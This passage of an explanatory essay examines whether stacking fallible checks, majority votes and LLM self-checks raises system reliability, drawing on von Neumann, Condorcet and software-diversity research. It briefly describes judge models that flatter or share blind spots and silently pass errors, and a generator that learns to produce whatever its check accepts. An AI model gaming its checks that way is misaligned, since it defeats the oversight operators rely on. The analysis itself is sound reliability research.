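# Does adding unreliable checks make a system more reliable? Redundancy, voting and language models that check themselves

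## What it means to add an unreliable check

Redundancy means giving a system more components than it needs, so that it keeps working when one fails. Some aircraft carry three copies of part of the flight-control system and follow whichever two agree. Disk arrays store enough extra data to rebuild the contents of a failed disk. The extra component can also fail, and it adds cost and complexity, so engineers have to work out in each case whether the larger system fails less often than the original.

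This old problem has taken a new form with large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next. People use them to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. They make mistakes that read as smoothly as the rest of their output. A common remedy is to ask another model, or the one that wrote the answer, to check each answer for errors. The people who build such systems disagree about whether this can work.

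### The dispute

The doubters' slogan, "We are trying to fix probability with more probability. That is a losing game," comes from an essay in the newsletter Steer Labs, quoted in a podcast transcript on the site Learning Library. According to the essay, a judge model prone to flattery or making things up will often invent a passing grade.

Paranj argues in *Fallacies of GenAI Development #3* that layers of defence protect a system only if they fail differently. A firewall misses unfamiliar protocols and an intrusion detector misses encrypted traffic, so each can catch attacks that the other misses. Two language models, however, have overlapping weaknesses. Paranj imagines a model that writes an access policy for a cloud service that looks restrictive but whose conditions, taken together, let anyone in. A second model passes the policy because it also judges the text by how it looks, and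 neither model works out the logic. After the breach the team adds a third model, which will pass the next such policy for the same reason. If a model is right 95% of the time and a second model catches 95% of its errors, only 0.25% of answers should be wrong and uncaught, which suggests a reliability of 99.75%. Paranj expects something closer to 95%, because inputs that defeat the first model are disproportionately likely to defeat the second.

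Shared training data is a plausible cause of the overlap. *LLM as validator antipattern* (2026) says that a judge that learned from the same internet text as the writer will find the same false statements credible. A model that checks itself should be the worst case, since the training is identical and the instructions often are too. As evidence, *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites an average of 64.5% of models' own errors surviving their self-checks. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* warns that a judge whose prompt mirrors the writer's prompt fails silently, with clean, high scores. Such a failure is harmful because it leaves the same errors in place and makes operators more confident in them.

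Most of modern computing supports the opposite view. Snover's *LLM Models Are Bullshit Engines* criticises the models as harshly as any sceptic does, but concludes that systems containing them can be reliable. The Internet Protocol can lose packets, duplicate them and deliver them out of order. The Transmission Control Protocol runs on top of it, numbers the packets, waits for acknowledgements and resends what went missing, which produces a dependable stream of data over an undependable network. Cosmic rays can flip bits in memory chips, and error-correcting codes restore them. In each case, engineers found out how the component fails, built something that detects that failure while the system runs, and decided how the system should respond. In a Hacker News thread reproduced by frontpage, one reader repeated the "losing game" line, and another replied that hard drives and network pipes are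 non-deterministic too.

Theory also supports this side. John von Neumann proved in 1956, as *Borrowed Judgment* recounts, that a computer built from error-prone components can be made as reliable as anyone likes. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for language models. On a fixed task that a model sometimes gets right, enough repeated attempts and enough calls to a fallible judge can in principle make the result as reliable as the user wants, without retraining. *Why LLMs Can Actually Judge Other LLMs (And It's Not Cheating)* answers the objection that this is like a student marking their own exam. It points out that medical researchers already estimate how common a disease is using flawed diagnostic tests, which still provide information when their error rates are known.

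The optimists themselves say that their guarantees hold only if failures are independent. That is easy to believe of failures caused by cosmic rays, but much less obvious for two models with a common ancestry, or for one model asked twice. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, work in the engineering tradition and want its methods applied to language models, but they also warn that models which share a design, training data or context can make similar errors, and that their agreement then overstates how reliable they are.

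### Terms

The *generator* produces an answer, a program or an action. A *check*, or verifier, accepts or rejects that output. When the same model does both jobs, its check is a *self-check*. In *self-correction*, the model makes a second pass and may replace its answer without any new outside evidence. The worst a check can do to a right answer is reject it, but self-correction can replace it with a wrong one.

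*Reliability* here means the share of the system's outputs that are correct. Answers the system withholds don't count, so it can raise its reliability by refusing to answer most inputs. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, therefore separately tracks coverage, the share of inputs that the system answers.

A check can make a *false accept*, passing a wrong answer, or a *false reject*, blocking a right one. The false-accept rate, *a*, is the share of the generator's wrong answers that the check accepts. The true-accept rate, *t*, is the share of the generator's right answers that it accepts, so the false-reject rate is 1 − *t*. Both rates depend on the generator as well as the check. A judge that catches most errors in a general test collection may catch hardly any of a particular generator's errors, and only the second rate matters when the judge is checking that generator.

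Two components have *independent errors* if one failing on an input doesn't change the probability that the other fails on it. They have *shared errors*, which engineers also call common-mode failures, if they fail on the same input more often than they would if their errors were independent. The standard example is two power supplies plugged into one socket. A *blind spot* is a class of wrong answers that a check always or almost always accepts.

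### Four arrangements

In a *chain*, each step uses the output of the one before, and the result is right only if every step is right. An AI agent that has to find a file, edit it and then run it works this way. Adding a step to a chain doesn't correct earlier failures, and the new step can fail too. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten succeed about 60% of the time. The chain is more reliable if the steps tend to fail on the same inputs, because fewer runs then contain a failure. Aksu's bounds for this chain range from 50% in the worst case to 95%, the reliability of a single step.

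A *majority vote* runs several generators, or one generator several times, and returns the most common answer. It removes errors that occur in only a minority of attempts, but it also adds a new way to fail, because it can outvote a correct answer. If each attempt at a yes-or-no question has an 80% chance of being right, the majority of three independent attempts is right 89.6% of the time. If that chance is only 40%, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt.

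An *accept-or-reject check* screens the generator's answers before they leave the system. It removes the wrong answers it catches but doesn't correct them, so the user gets no answer in those cases. It also rejects some right answers, which are called false rejects. Under Aksu's law, acceptance multiplies the odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, by the check's *likelihood ratio*, *t*/*a*, where *t* is the share of right answers it accepts and *a* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. When *t* = *a*, the check leaves the odds unchanged and only causes delay and lost output.

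A *loop* sends a rejected task back to the generator for another attempt, until the check accepts an output or the budget runs out. This recovers output that a plain check would have withheld, but it also gives the generator several chances to produce a wrong answer that the check accepts. These arrangements can be combined. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, have several model checkers vote on each output and generate a new one until enough of them approve.

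### A check in counts

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. A check accepts 95% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so it passes 760 right answers and 60 wrong ones. Of the 820 answers that pass, 92.7% are right, up from 80% before the check. The odds that an answer is right rise from 4:1 to 12.7:1, because the check multiplies them by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. The check also rejects 40 right answers along with 140 wrong ones.

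This check misses almost a third of errors, yet it still removes 70% of the wrong answers from the output. So adding "more probability" does not, in general, ruin the scheme.

The table keeps the true-accept rate at 95% and lets the false-accept rate rise.

| Check | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Total passed | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 80.0% |
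| *a* = 30% | 760 | 60 | 820 | 92.7% |
| *a* = 75% | 760 | 150 | 910 | 83.5% |
| *a* = 95% | 760 | 190 | 950 | 80.0% |
| *a* = 100% | 760 | 200 | 960 | 79.2% |

In the last row, all the generator's errors lie in the check's blind spot. Reliability is slightly lower than with no check, because the check blocks only right answers, yet an operator watching the pass rate would see it rise from 82% to 96%. This row illustrates the sceptics' case, which requires only that *a* comes close to *t* when a model checks errors like its own, not that probabilistic checks are useless in general. The example's 30% false-accept rate may well be too low. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports that model judges caught less than 25% of wrong outputs when the outputs were feedback about students' programs, a false-accept rate above 75%.

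### Random slips and systematic errors

Whether a second look helps depends largely on why the first answer was wrong. A language model usually picks each next piece of text partly at random from several likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers on different attempts. Some errors are *random slips*: the model drops a minus sign on one attempt and keeps it on the next. Others are *systematic errors*, which recur on every attempt because they come from something the model learned or from the way it reads the question. *Your model's confidence score is a vibe, not a probability* (2026) notes that consistency "measures stability, not truth", because a model that picked up a wrong fact in training will converge on it in repeated answers. Scientific American describes a method in which a second model looks for inconsistency among several answers from the first. This method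 can therefore expose a slip, but not a mistake that appears in every answer.

Making the model less random would not help. One commenter in the Hacker News thread observed that a deterministic model would produce the same false answer every time. A second attempt can succeed where the first failed because the model's output is random.

This matters a lot in the loop, where the generator tries again after each rejection. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions and a check with *a* = 30%, suppose first that all the generator's errors are random slips, so that every attempt at every question has an independent 80% chance of being right. The loop then ends with an accepted answer to practically all 1,000 questions, after an average of 1.2 attempts per question. About 927 of the answers are right. Reliability is the same 92.7% as before, but users get 927 right answers instead of the 760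 they got from the check without retries.

Now suppose that the errors are systematic, so the generator always gets the same 800 questions right and the same 200 wrong. Suppose also that the check is a model that gives an independent verdict each round, at the same rates. The first pass again gives 92.7% reliability. But the generator then repeats each of the 140 rejected wrong answers, which has another 30% chance of being accepted. After three rounds reliability is down to 85.9%, and if the loop runs until every answer has passed, reliability returns to 80%, the same as with no check.

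Real models make both kinds of error, and the mixture may change as they improve. *The Smarter AI Gets, the Less You Can Trust It* (2026) describes a study from the AI company Anthropic, which found that as models become more capable, their failures on hard tasks become less predictable. Repetition could then fix more errors than the sceptics assume, though a second attempt does not always avoid an unpredictable error.

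### Deterministic checks

Snover encountered a systematic error while building a program that stages debates between AI models. The program allowed fifteen kinds of argumentative move, but the model kept inventing others, even after Snover told it that only those fifteen existed. He then added a self-check, an instruction to compare the move with the list and stop if it was not there, but the model still invented moves. A few lines of ordinary code solved the problem by looking up the move in the list. If the move was missing, the code substituted the closest legitimate one, or asked the model again when nothing was close enough. This is one developer's account of one program, and it gives no counts, but the self-check failed at a task that was about as easy as checking gets.

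The lookup is a *deterministic check*, a fixed procedure that always gives the same verdict on the same input. Other examples are compilers, test suites and proof checkers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises builders to use a deterministic check wherever one exists and never to let the generating model judge its own output. Such a check has two advantages. If it rejects a wrong answer once, it will reject that answer every time, so resubmitting the answer cannot get it accepted. Its verdict also doesn't depend on how plausible the text sounds, so there is no particular reason to expect its blind spots to match the generator's errors.

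A rule that always gives the same verdict on the same input can still be wrong, so *a* and *t* apply to rules as much as to models. The rule-based citation checker in *Stop asking large language models to verify large language models* rejected no genuine sources but accepted 33 of 52 fabricated ones, a false-accept rate of 63%. *Automation and Validation* notes that even with a proof checker, the more likely problem is that people have proved the wrong statement.

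## What redundancy gains when errors are independent

### Two copies and three

Suppose a component answers yes-or-no questions and gets a share *p* of them wrong. Run three copies whose errors are independent, and return the answer that at least two of them give. This majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong or if all three are. There are three possible pairs, and each is the wrong pair with probability *p*²(1 − *p*). All three copies fail together with probability *p*³. The error of the vote is therefore

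3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Voting cuts an error rate of 10% to 2.8%, a factor of 3.6, and an error rate of 1% to 0.03%, a factor of 34. The vote goes wrong only if at least two components fail together, and the chance of that is roughly proportional to the square of *p*. Voting therefore reduces the error rate by a larger factor when the components are more reliable.

Two copies gain much less. With *p* = 10%, both copies are right on 81% of questions, both are wrong on 1%, and they disagree on the other 18%. A disagreement shows that one copy has failed, but not which one. If the system has to answer and picks a copy at random, it is wrong on 1% of questions plus half of 18%, or 10%, the same as a single copy. The second copy helps only if the system can withhold its answer or get help from elsewhere. If it withholds its answer whenever the copies disagree, it answers 82% of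 questions and gets 98.8% of those right. A third copy lets the system answer every question.

### Larger votes and Condorcet's theorem

With an odd number *n* of voters, the majority is wrong when more than half are wrong. Its error rate is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are wrong. The table gives the result for three kinds of voter.

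| Voters | Each wrong 10% of the time | Each wrong 40% | Each wrong 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 31.7% | 68.3% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| 101 | practically 0 | about 2% | about 98% |

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, his theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority. If all voters have the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of each other, then the majority's reliability increases with the size of the group and approaches 100%.

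Adding two voters to a group with an odd number of members shows why. The newcomers can change the outcome only if the majority was ahead by one vote and both newcomers vote against it. A one-vote majority is wrong with probability *p*, just like a single voter. So in these close cases, the newcomers correct a wrong result with probability *p*(1 − *p*)² and overturn a right one with probability (1 − *p*)*p*². The ratio of the first probability to the second is (1 − *p*) to *p*, so the newcomers help if *p* is below one half.

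If *p* is above one half, then by the same argument each added pair makes the group more likely to be wrong, and a very large group is almost certain to be wrong. If *p* is exactly one half, the votes carry no information, so the size of the group makes no difference.

When a question has more than two possible answers, a vote can pick the correct one even if each voter is right less than half the time. Aksu shows that in a large enough vote the correct answer only has to be more common than each wrong answer. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and divides the other 60% equally among six wrong answers. The right answer will win a large vote, because each wrong answer comes up only 10% of the time. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, that answer will win.

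When voters are only slightly better than chance, it takes many of them to make the majority reliable. The number required grows with the inverse square of the difference between their accuracy and one half. If each voter is right 55% of the time, it takes about 950 of them to bring the majority's error down to 0.1%. Aksu uses a simpler formula that overstates the number somewhat, and gets about 1,400.

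### When the vote counter can fail

All of this assumes that the vote counter never makes a mistake. John von Neumann (1952) dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, which he presented in five lectures at the California Institute of Technology and published in 1956. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he guessed that reliable machines made of unreliable parts must be possible because animal brains perform long computations with noisy parts.

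Von Neumann's machines consist of logic elements, each with a few yes-or-no inputs and one output. Each element produces the wrong output with probability ε in every operation, independently of everything else in the machine.

He began with a machine that has no error correction, a memory element that feeds its output back into its own input and should hold one bit forever. Each cycle flips the bit with probability ε, so its chance of being right falls toward one half, and the remaining gap is multiplied by 1 − 2ε each cycle. If ε is 0.5%, the bit is right 68% of the time after 100 cycles and 50.3% of the time after 500, when it carries almost no information about the original input.

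The natural remedy is to build the circuit three times and send the three outputs to a majority element. That element fails with probability ε too. The final output is wrong if the vote is wrong and the element works, or if the vote is right and the element fails. If each input is wrong with probability *p*, this happens with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3*p*² − 2*p*³).

With ε = 1% and *p* = 10%, the error after the vote is 3.7%, compared with 2.8% for a perfect counter. Feeding three such outputs into another majority element lowers the error to 1.4%, and further rounds bring it close to 1.03%. It cannot fall below 1%, because the last element alone fails that often. The same limit applies to every machine whose answer comes from a single element, however much redundancy precedes it.

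If ε is one sixth or more, the majority elements add errors faster than they remove them, and after enough rounds the output is no better than a coin toss.

The limit of one sixth applies only to repeated votes on the same bit. A computation also has to combine different bits, and their errors add up. An element with three inputs, each wrong with probability *p*, can be wrong with probability as high as ε + 3*p*. Von Neumann therefore alternated computing elements with majority elements and calculated that, in this construction, the votes remove as much error as the computing adds only if ε is below 0.73%. Keeping the final error to 2% requires elements that fail no more than 0.41% of the time.

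The scheme is useless in practice because each extra step in the longest chain of operations roughly triples the size of the circuit. A computation 160 steps deep would need about 3¹⁶⁰, or 2 × 10⁷⁶, elements, which von Neumann estimated was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

### Bundles of wires

Von Neumann's better construction replaces each wire with a bundle of *N* wires that should all carry the same bit, and each element with *N* elements working in parallel, so one faulty element spoils only one wire out of thousands. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a yes and "no" if at most 7% do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction.

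Errors still accumulate as bundles pass through the machine. Von Neumann gives the example of a majority operation on three bundles of five wires. Two bundles should carry a yes, but each has one wrong wire, and the third correctly carries a no. If the two wrong wires go to different elements, the output bundle has two wrong wires.

Each computing stage therefore needs a *restoring stage* after it. In the version with majority elements, the restoring stage splits every wire into three, shuffles the resulting wires, and feeds them in threes to majority elements. If a share α of the wires in a bundle was wrong before, about 3α² − 2α³ are wrong afterwards, which is the same formula as for a three-way vote. For example, if 21% of the wires were wrong before, about 11% are wrong afterwards, not counting new failures in the restoring elements.

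The shuffle is essential. Without it, each majority element would receive three copies of the same wire, and the vote could not correct anything.

Von Neumann used a different element for his numerical results. It is now called a NAND gate, and it outputs "no" only when both inputs are "yes". A NAND gate used for restoring also inverts the bit, so restoring takes two layers. With the computing layer, that makes 3*N* gates for every gate in the original design. He calculated that the scheme works only if ε is below 1.07%. Above that, the risk of malfunction stays above a fixed level no matter how large the bundles are.

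Below the limit, the risk of malfunction falls very quickly as bundles get larger. With ε = 0.5%, von Neumann's table gives a risk per operation of 2.7% for bundles of 1,000 wires, 4 in a million for 5,000 wires, and 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 10,000. An editor later recalculated the table and got somewhat higher probabilities, but the difference hardly affects the number of wires a machine needs.

Von Neumann's example is a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every 5 microseconds on average, which should run for eight hours between errors. With no redundancy and ε = 0.5%, its tubes would fail 2.5 million times a second. Eight hours of running involves 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, so the probability of each one failing must be at most about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. According to his table, this takes bundles of 14,000 wires. Making the bundles 25% larger would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable.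 He considered redundancy on this scale impractical with the technology of the time, but not unreasonable for the tiny components of a nervous system.

This construction also removes the floor, because a whole bundle of wires carries the answer and no single element decides it. The floor returns if one unreliable element has to reduce the bundle to a single wire.

### The threshold in later work

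Von Neumann's limits of 0.73% and 1.07% apply only to his constructions. Later researchers asked how much noise any construction could tolerate, and got exact answers for *formulas*, circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Here "reliable" means that the final error stays below some fixed value under one half, however complicated the task is. It can't mean an error close to zero, because the final error is at least the error rate of the last gate.

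Hajek and Weller (1991) proved in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* that the noise limit for gates with three inputs is exactly one sixth, the same value that von Neumann found for repeated votes on one bit. They also showed that once the noise reaches that level, no other three-input gate preserves a bit better than a majority gate.

Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found that formulas built from two-input NAND gates can compute reliably only if the gates' error rate is below (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.86%. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that no other choice of two-input gates raises this limit, and conjectured that it also holds for circuits in general. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable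 Computation*, had already found the limit for gates with any odd number of inputs, which is 23.3% for five inputs.

These tolerances are much higher than von Neumann's, but some require knowing the failure rate precisely. Hajek and Weller's construction tolerates failure rates up to one sixth if every gate fails at exactly the stated rate. If the stated rate is only an upper bound, the best guarantee they cite for three-input gates is 8.4%.

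In theory, the redundancy per part grows only with the logarithm of the circuit's size. Gács's *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (1986) reports that von Neumann's approach replaces a circuit of *n* perfect parts with one of *n* log *n* unreliable parts, up to a constant factor. *Tradeoffs on the volume of fault-tolerant circuits* (2025) gives the same rate of growth for circuits whose gates fail at random. However, the constant can be large, as von Neumann's 14,000 wires show.

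### How checks multiply the odds

A check rejects answers instead of outvoting them, and simple counting gives its effect. Suppose a share *r* of the generator's answers are right. Then a share *rt* of all its answers are right and accepted, and a share (1 − *r*)*a* are wrong and accepted. Among accepted answers, the odds of being right are

*rt* / ((1 − *r*)*a*) = *r*/(1 − *r*) × *t*/*a*.

This is why each acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *t*/*a*. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, one check with *t* = 0.95 and *a* = 0.30 raised the share of right answers from 80% to 92.7%. If an answer must also pass a second check with the same rates and independent errors, the odds grow by the same factor again, and 97.6% of accepted answers are right.

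| Independent checks | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Odds | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 4 to 1 | 80.0% |
| 1 | 760 | 60 | 12.7 to 1 | 92.7% |
| 2 | 722 | 18 | 40 to 1 | 97.6% |
| 3 | 685.9 | 5.4 | 127 to 1 | 99.2% |

Every two checks of this quality multiply the odds that an accepted answer is right by about ten. Each check also rejects 5% of the right answers that reach it, so three checks together reject 114 of the original 800.

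Aksu's *Odds Law* builds a general theory on this rule. It covers any solver, including a person, an algorithm or a language model pipeline, though it is a mathematical result and does not rest on measurements of language models. To bring the error down to δ, the number of independent checks must be at least

[log((1 − δ)/δ) + log((1 − *r*)/*r*)] / log(*t*/*a*).

The number of checks needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. In Aksu's example, a solver is right 55% of the time, and each check has *t* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.2, so passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 4. The share of accepted answers that are right rises to 83.0% with one check, 95.1% with two, 98.7% with three and above 99.9% with five.

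Only about 18% of the solver's attempts pass all five checks, so the system needs between five and six attempts per accepted answer. Even if it runs every check on every attempt, that takes about 33 calls. Voting alone would need about 950 attempts from the same solver to reach the same reliability. This comparison favours checks because it assumes a good check, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and a solver that is barely better than chance.

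If *t*/*a* is above 1, enough independent checks can reach any reliability short of 100%, but if it is exactly 1, they don't improve reliability. A check with a ratio below 1 is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one, but Aksu points out that the operator can still use it by swapping its verdicts. If a check accepts 30% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, treating its rejections as acceptances gives a ratio of 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. This works only if the operator knows that the original ratio is below 1.

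Checks can make accepted answers reliable even when the generator is usually wrong, which a majority vote on a yes-or-no question cannot do. If a generator is right 10% of the time, passing all five of Aksu's checks moves the odds that an answer is right from 9 to 1 against to about 114 to 1 in favour, so 99.1% of accepted answers are right. Each accepted answer takes about 30 attempts on average.

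### Long chains

If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. If every step is run three times and only the majority result passes to the next step, the error per step falls from 1% to 0.0298%, and the whole chain succeeds 97.1% of the time. Five votes per step raise this to 99.9%.

Voting only at the end works much less well. If the system runs the whole chain three times, at least two of the runs are right only 30.4% of the time, which is worse than a single run. By the end of the chain, each run is more likely to be wrong than right, so by Condorcet's theorem a majority vote lowers accuracy. The system has to correct errors while each result is still likely to be right, which is why von Neumann put a restoring stage after every operation.

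The number of votes needed per step grows slowly with the length of the chain. If each vote is right 99% of the time, nine votes per step give a 98.8% chance of getting a million steps all right. That chain is 10,000 times as long as the 100-step one, but it needs only three times as many votes per step, nine instead of three. Researchers have since used voting at each step to get language models through a task of about a million steps.

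However, the vote counter has to be far more reliable than the steps. If it returns the wrong result at 0.1% of steps, the 100-step chain with three votes per step succeeds 87.8% of the time instead of 97.1%, and most of the failures come from the counter. Counter errors are easy to avoid in software when ordinary code can compare the answers. If a language model has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, its mistakes are also counter errors.

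Checks can protect a chain in the same way. Aksu considers a task that splits into three subtasks at each of four levels, making 121 parts in total. The solver gets each of the smallest parts right 55% of the time, and combining correct results works 90% of the time. Without checks, the chance of success is 15% with one level of splitting and 0.3% with two. To get the whole four-level task right 99% of the time, each part's chance of failure can be at most 0.01/121. That takes seven checks per part if each check multiplies the odds that the part is right by 4.

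### What each result assumes

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are equally competent and that their errors are independent. Keeping voters apart does not guarantee independence. People who vote in secret and never talk to each other may still rely on the same misleading evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

Von Neumann assumed that every element fails at a constant rate, independently of its inputs, its history and the other elements. He himself called the constant rate unrealistic. Gács adds that von Neumann also had to treat the design's intricate wiring as free of errors. In a machine with feedback, an error can return to the element that made it and persist, so the shuffling between stages has to keep the wires that carry errors spread at random.

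Even when these conditions hold, extra copies protect only against random failures. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) describes a network of simple artificial neurons with several copies of every unit. The next layer outvotes a single wrong copy, so random flips cause a failure only when two wrong copies enter the same vote. The extra copies do not increase the network's tolerance of systematic errors.

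The odds rule for a single check is arithmetic, as long as *t* and *a* are the values for the generator in question. Multiplying the ratios of several checks also requires independence, which means that a wrong answer that has passed one check is no more likely than other wrong answers to pass the next.

The rates must also stay the same once the check is in use. Aksu shows that they change if the generator learns to produce whatever the check accepts. *a* is then the acceptance rate for the most convincing wrong answers the generator can find. If the check accepts those as often as right answers, passing the check no longer improves the odds that an answer is right.

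The calculations for voted chains assume that the task divides into steps whose results can be compared before the next step begins. They also assume that errors are independent, both between copies at the same step and between steps. If every copy makes the same mistake at a step, voting passes it on, and one such step is enough to make the whole chain fail.

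## What redundancy gains when errors are shared

Three copies of one program contain the same mistakes, so a vote among them protects against faulty hardware but not faulty code. To guard against programming mistakes, engineers had separate teams write the same program from one specification and let the finished versions vote. They hoped teams that never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions written by even perfectly separated teams should be expected to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

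### Some inputs are harder for everyone

Imagine all the programmers who might have taken the job, and let θ(*x*) be the share of them whose program would fail on input *x*. Pick two of these programs at random. On any particular input they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². A system in use meets many different inputs, so its failure rate is the average of θ² over all of them. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

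P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and is zero only if every input is equally hard. The dependence comes from differences in difficulty between inputs, so rare failures can be strongly dependent and common ones independent.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this with tossing two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. Tails on one coin makes the 60% condition more likely, and so makes tails on the other more likely.

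The effect can be much larger when a few inputs cause most of the failures. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which 99% of inputs cause no failures, and each of the rest causes between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two randomly chosen programs would both fail 0.0034% of the time, but they actually both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. When one program fails, the other also fails 64% of the time.

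Language models show the same pattern when they attempt a problem repeatedly. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves each of 128 maths problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include at least one right answer 96% of the time. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

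Difficulty can also vary for reasons unrelated to how programmers think. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes program outputs computed by joining several conditions with "or". An error in one condition shows only when all the others are false, because any true condition makes the output true. Suppose the others are all false on 1% of inputs, and two programs have independent internal errors with rates *u* and *v*. Their visible failure rates are then 0.01*u* and 0.01*v*, and they visibly fail together at a rate of 0.01*uv*. This is 100 times the product of the two visible rates, even though the internal errors are independent.

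### More versions, up to a point

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they used distributions they considered plausible. In one, all programs are correct on the same 99% or so of inputs, and between 1% and 10% of programs fail on each of the others. A single version fails twice in 10,000 runs. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail less than once in a billion runs. Because they share difficult inputs, reaching that rate takes 17 versions, though five still reduce the failure rate by a factor of about 100.

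This improvement continues because no more than half of the programmers in the example get any given input wrong. When more than half do, Condorcet's theorem works in reverse, and a larger vote is more likely to be wrong. Suppose that all programs handle the same 99% of inputs correctly, but 60% of them fail on each of the remaining inputs. A single version then fails only 0.6% of the time, but voting raises the failure rate to 0.65% with three versions and to 1% with a very large number.

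As the number of versions grows, the vote's failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of the programmers fail, plus half the share on which exactly half fail. Eckhardt and Lee also construct a mixed case in which seven versions are best. Up to seven, added versions correct more failures on the easier inputs than they cause on the hardest ones. Beyond seven, the failure rate rises but stays below that of a single version.

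### Different methods of development

Eckhardt and Lee treat all the programmers as one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, generalised the model to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the chance that one version of each kind fails is

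P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose that half of all inputs are calculations and half are text. Method A produces programs that fail on 1.8% of the calculations and 0.2% of the text, and method B does the reverse, so each program fails on 1% of inputs overall. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.01% of inputs. Two programs written with method A fail together on 0.0164%, and one program from each method on 0.0036%.

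Bishop describes how such a negative correlation arose between real faults in two versions of a reactor protection program. Both faults affected a single-bit output, but the errors from one were always a wrong 1 and those from the other a wrong 0. The two faults could never cause errors at the same time, because either 1 or 0 had to be correct.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. They know of one calculation that found one, but it used data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, and they call the case contrived. It is safer to assume only that a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair, which follows because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative. If AA and BB pairs fail together equally often, a mixed pair does so no more often than either.

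This applies to systems that fail only if every version fails. Under majority voting, diversity can make a system less reliable. Suppose three rare inputs each come up 0.1% of the time. Programs from method A always fail on the first and second, programs from B on the second and third, and programs from C on the first and third. Three programs from the same method fail together on 0.2% of inputs, but one from each method gives a wrong majority on all three rare inputs, or 0.3%. A second method may also have different weaknesses from the first but produce such poor programs that two programs from the first method would be safer than one from each.

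### How many votes a correlated panel is worth

In 1993 Krishna Ladha reached a similar result in the political theory of voting, using a theorem by Bruno de Finetti to extend Condorcet's theorem to correlated votes. If voters are interchangeable and there is no limit to how many could join, their votes behave as though chance first picked a shared probability of error for the question, and each voter then erred independently with that probability. The shared probability plays the same role as θ. The majority of a very large group is wrong on exactly those questions where the shared probability exceeds one half.

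A simple formula summarises how much correlation costs. Let ρ be the correlation between any two votes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average of *k* votes is (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k* times the variance of one vote. For *n* independent votes the factor is 1/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

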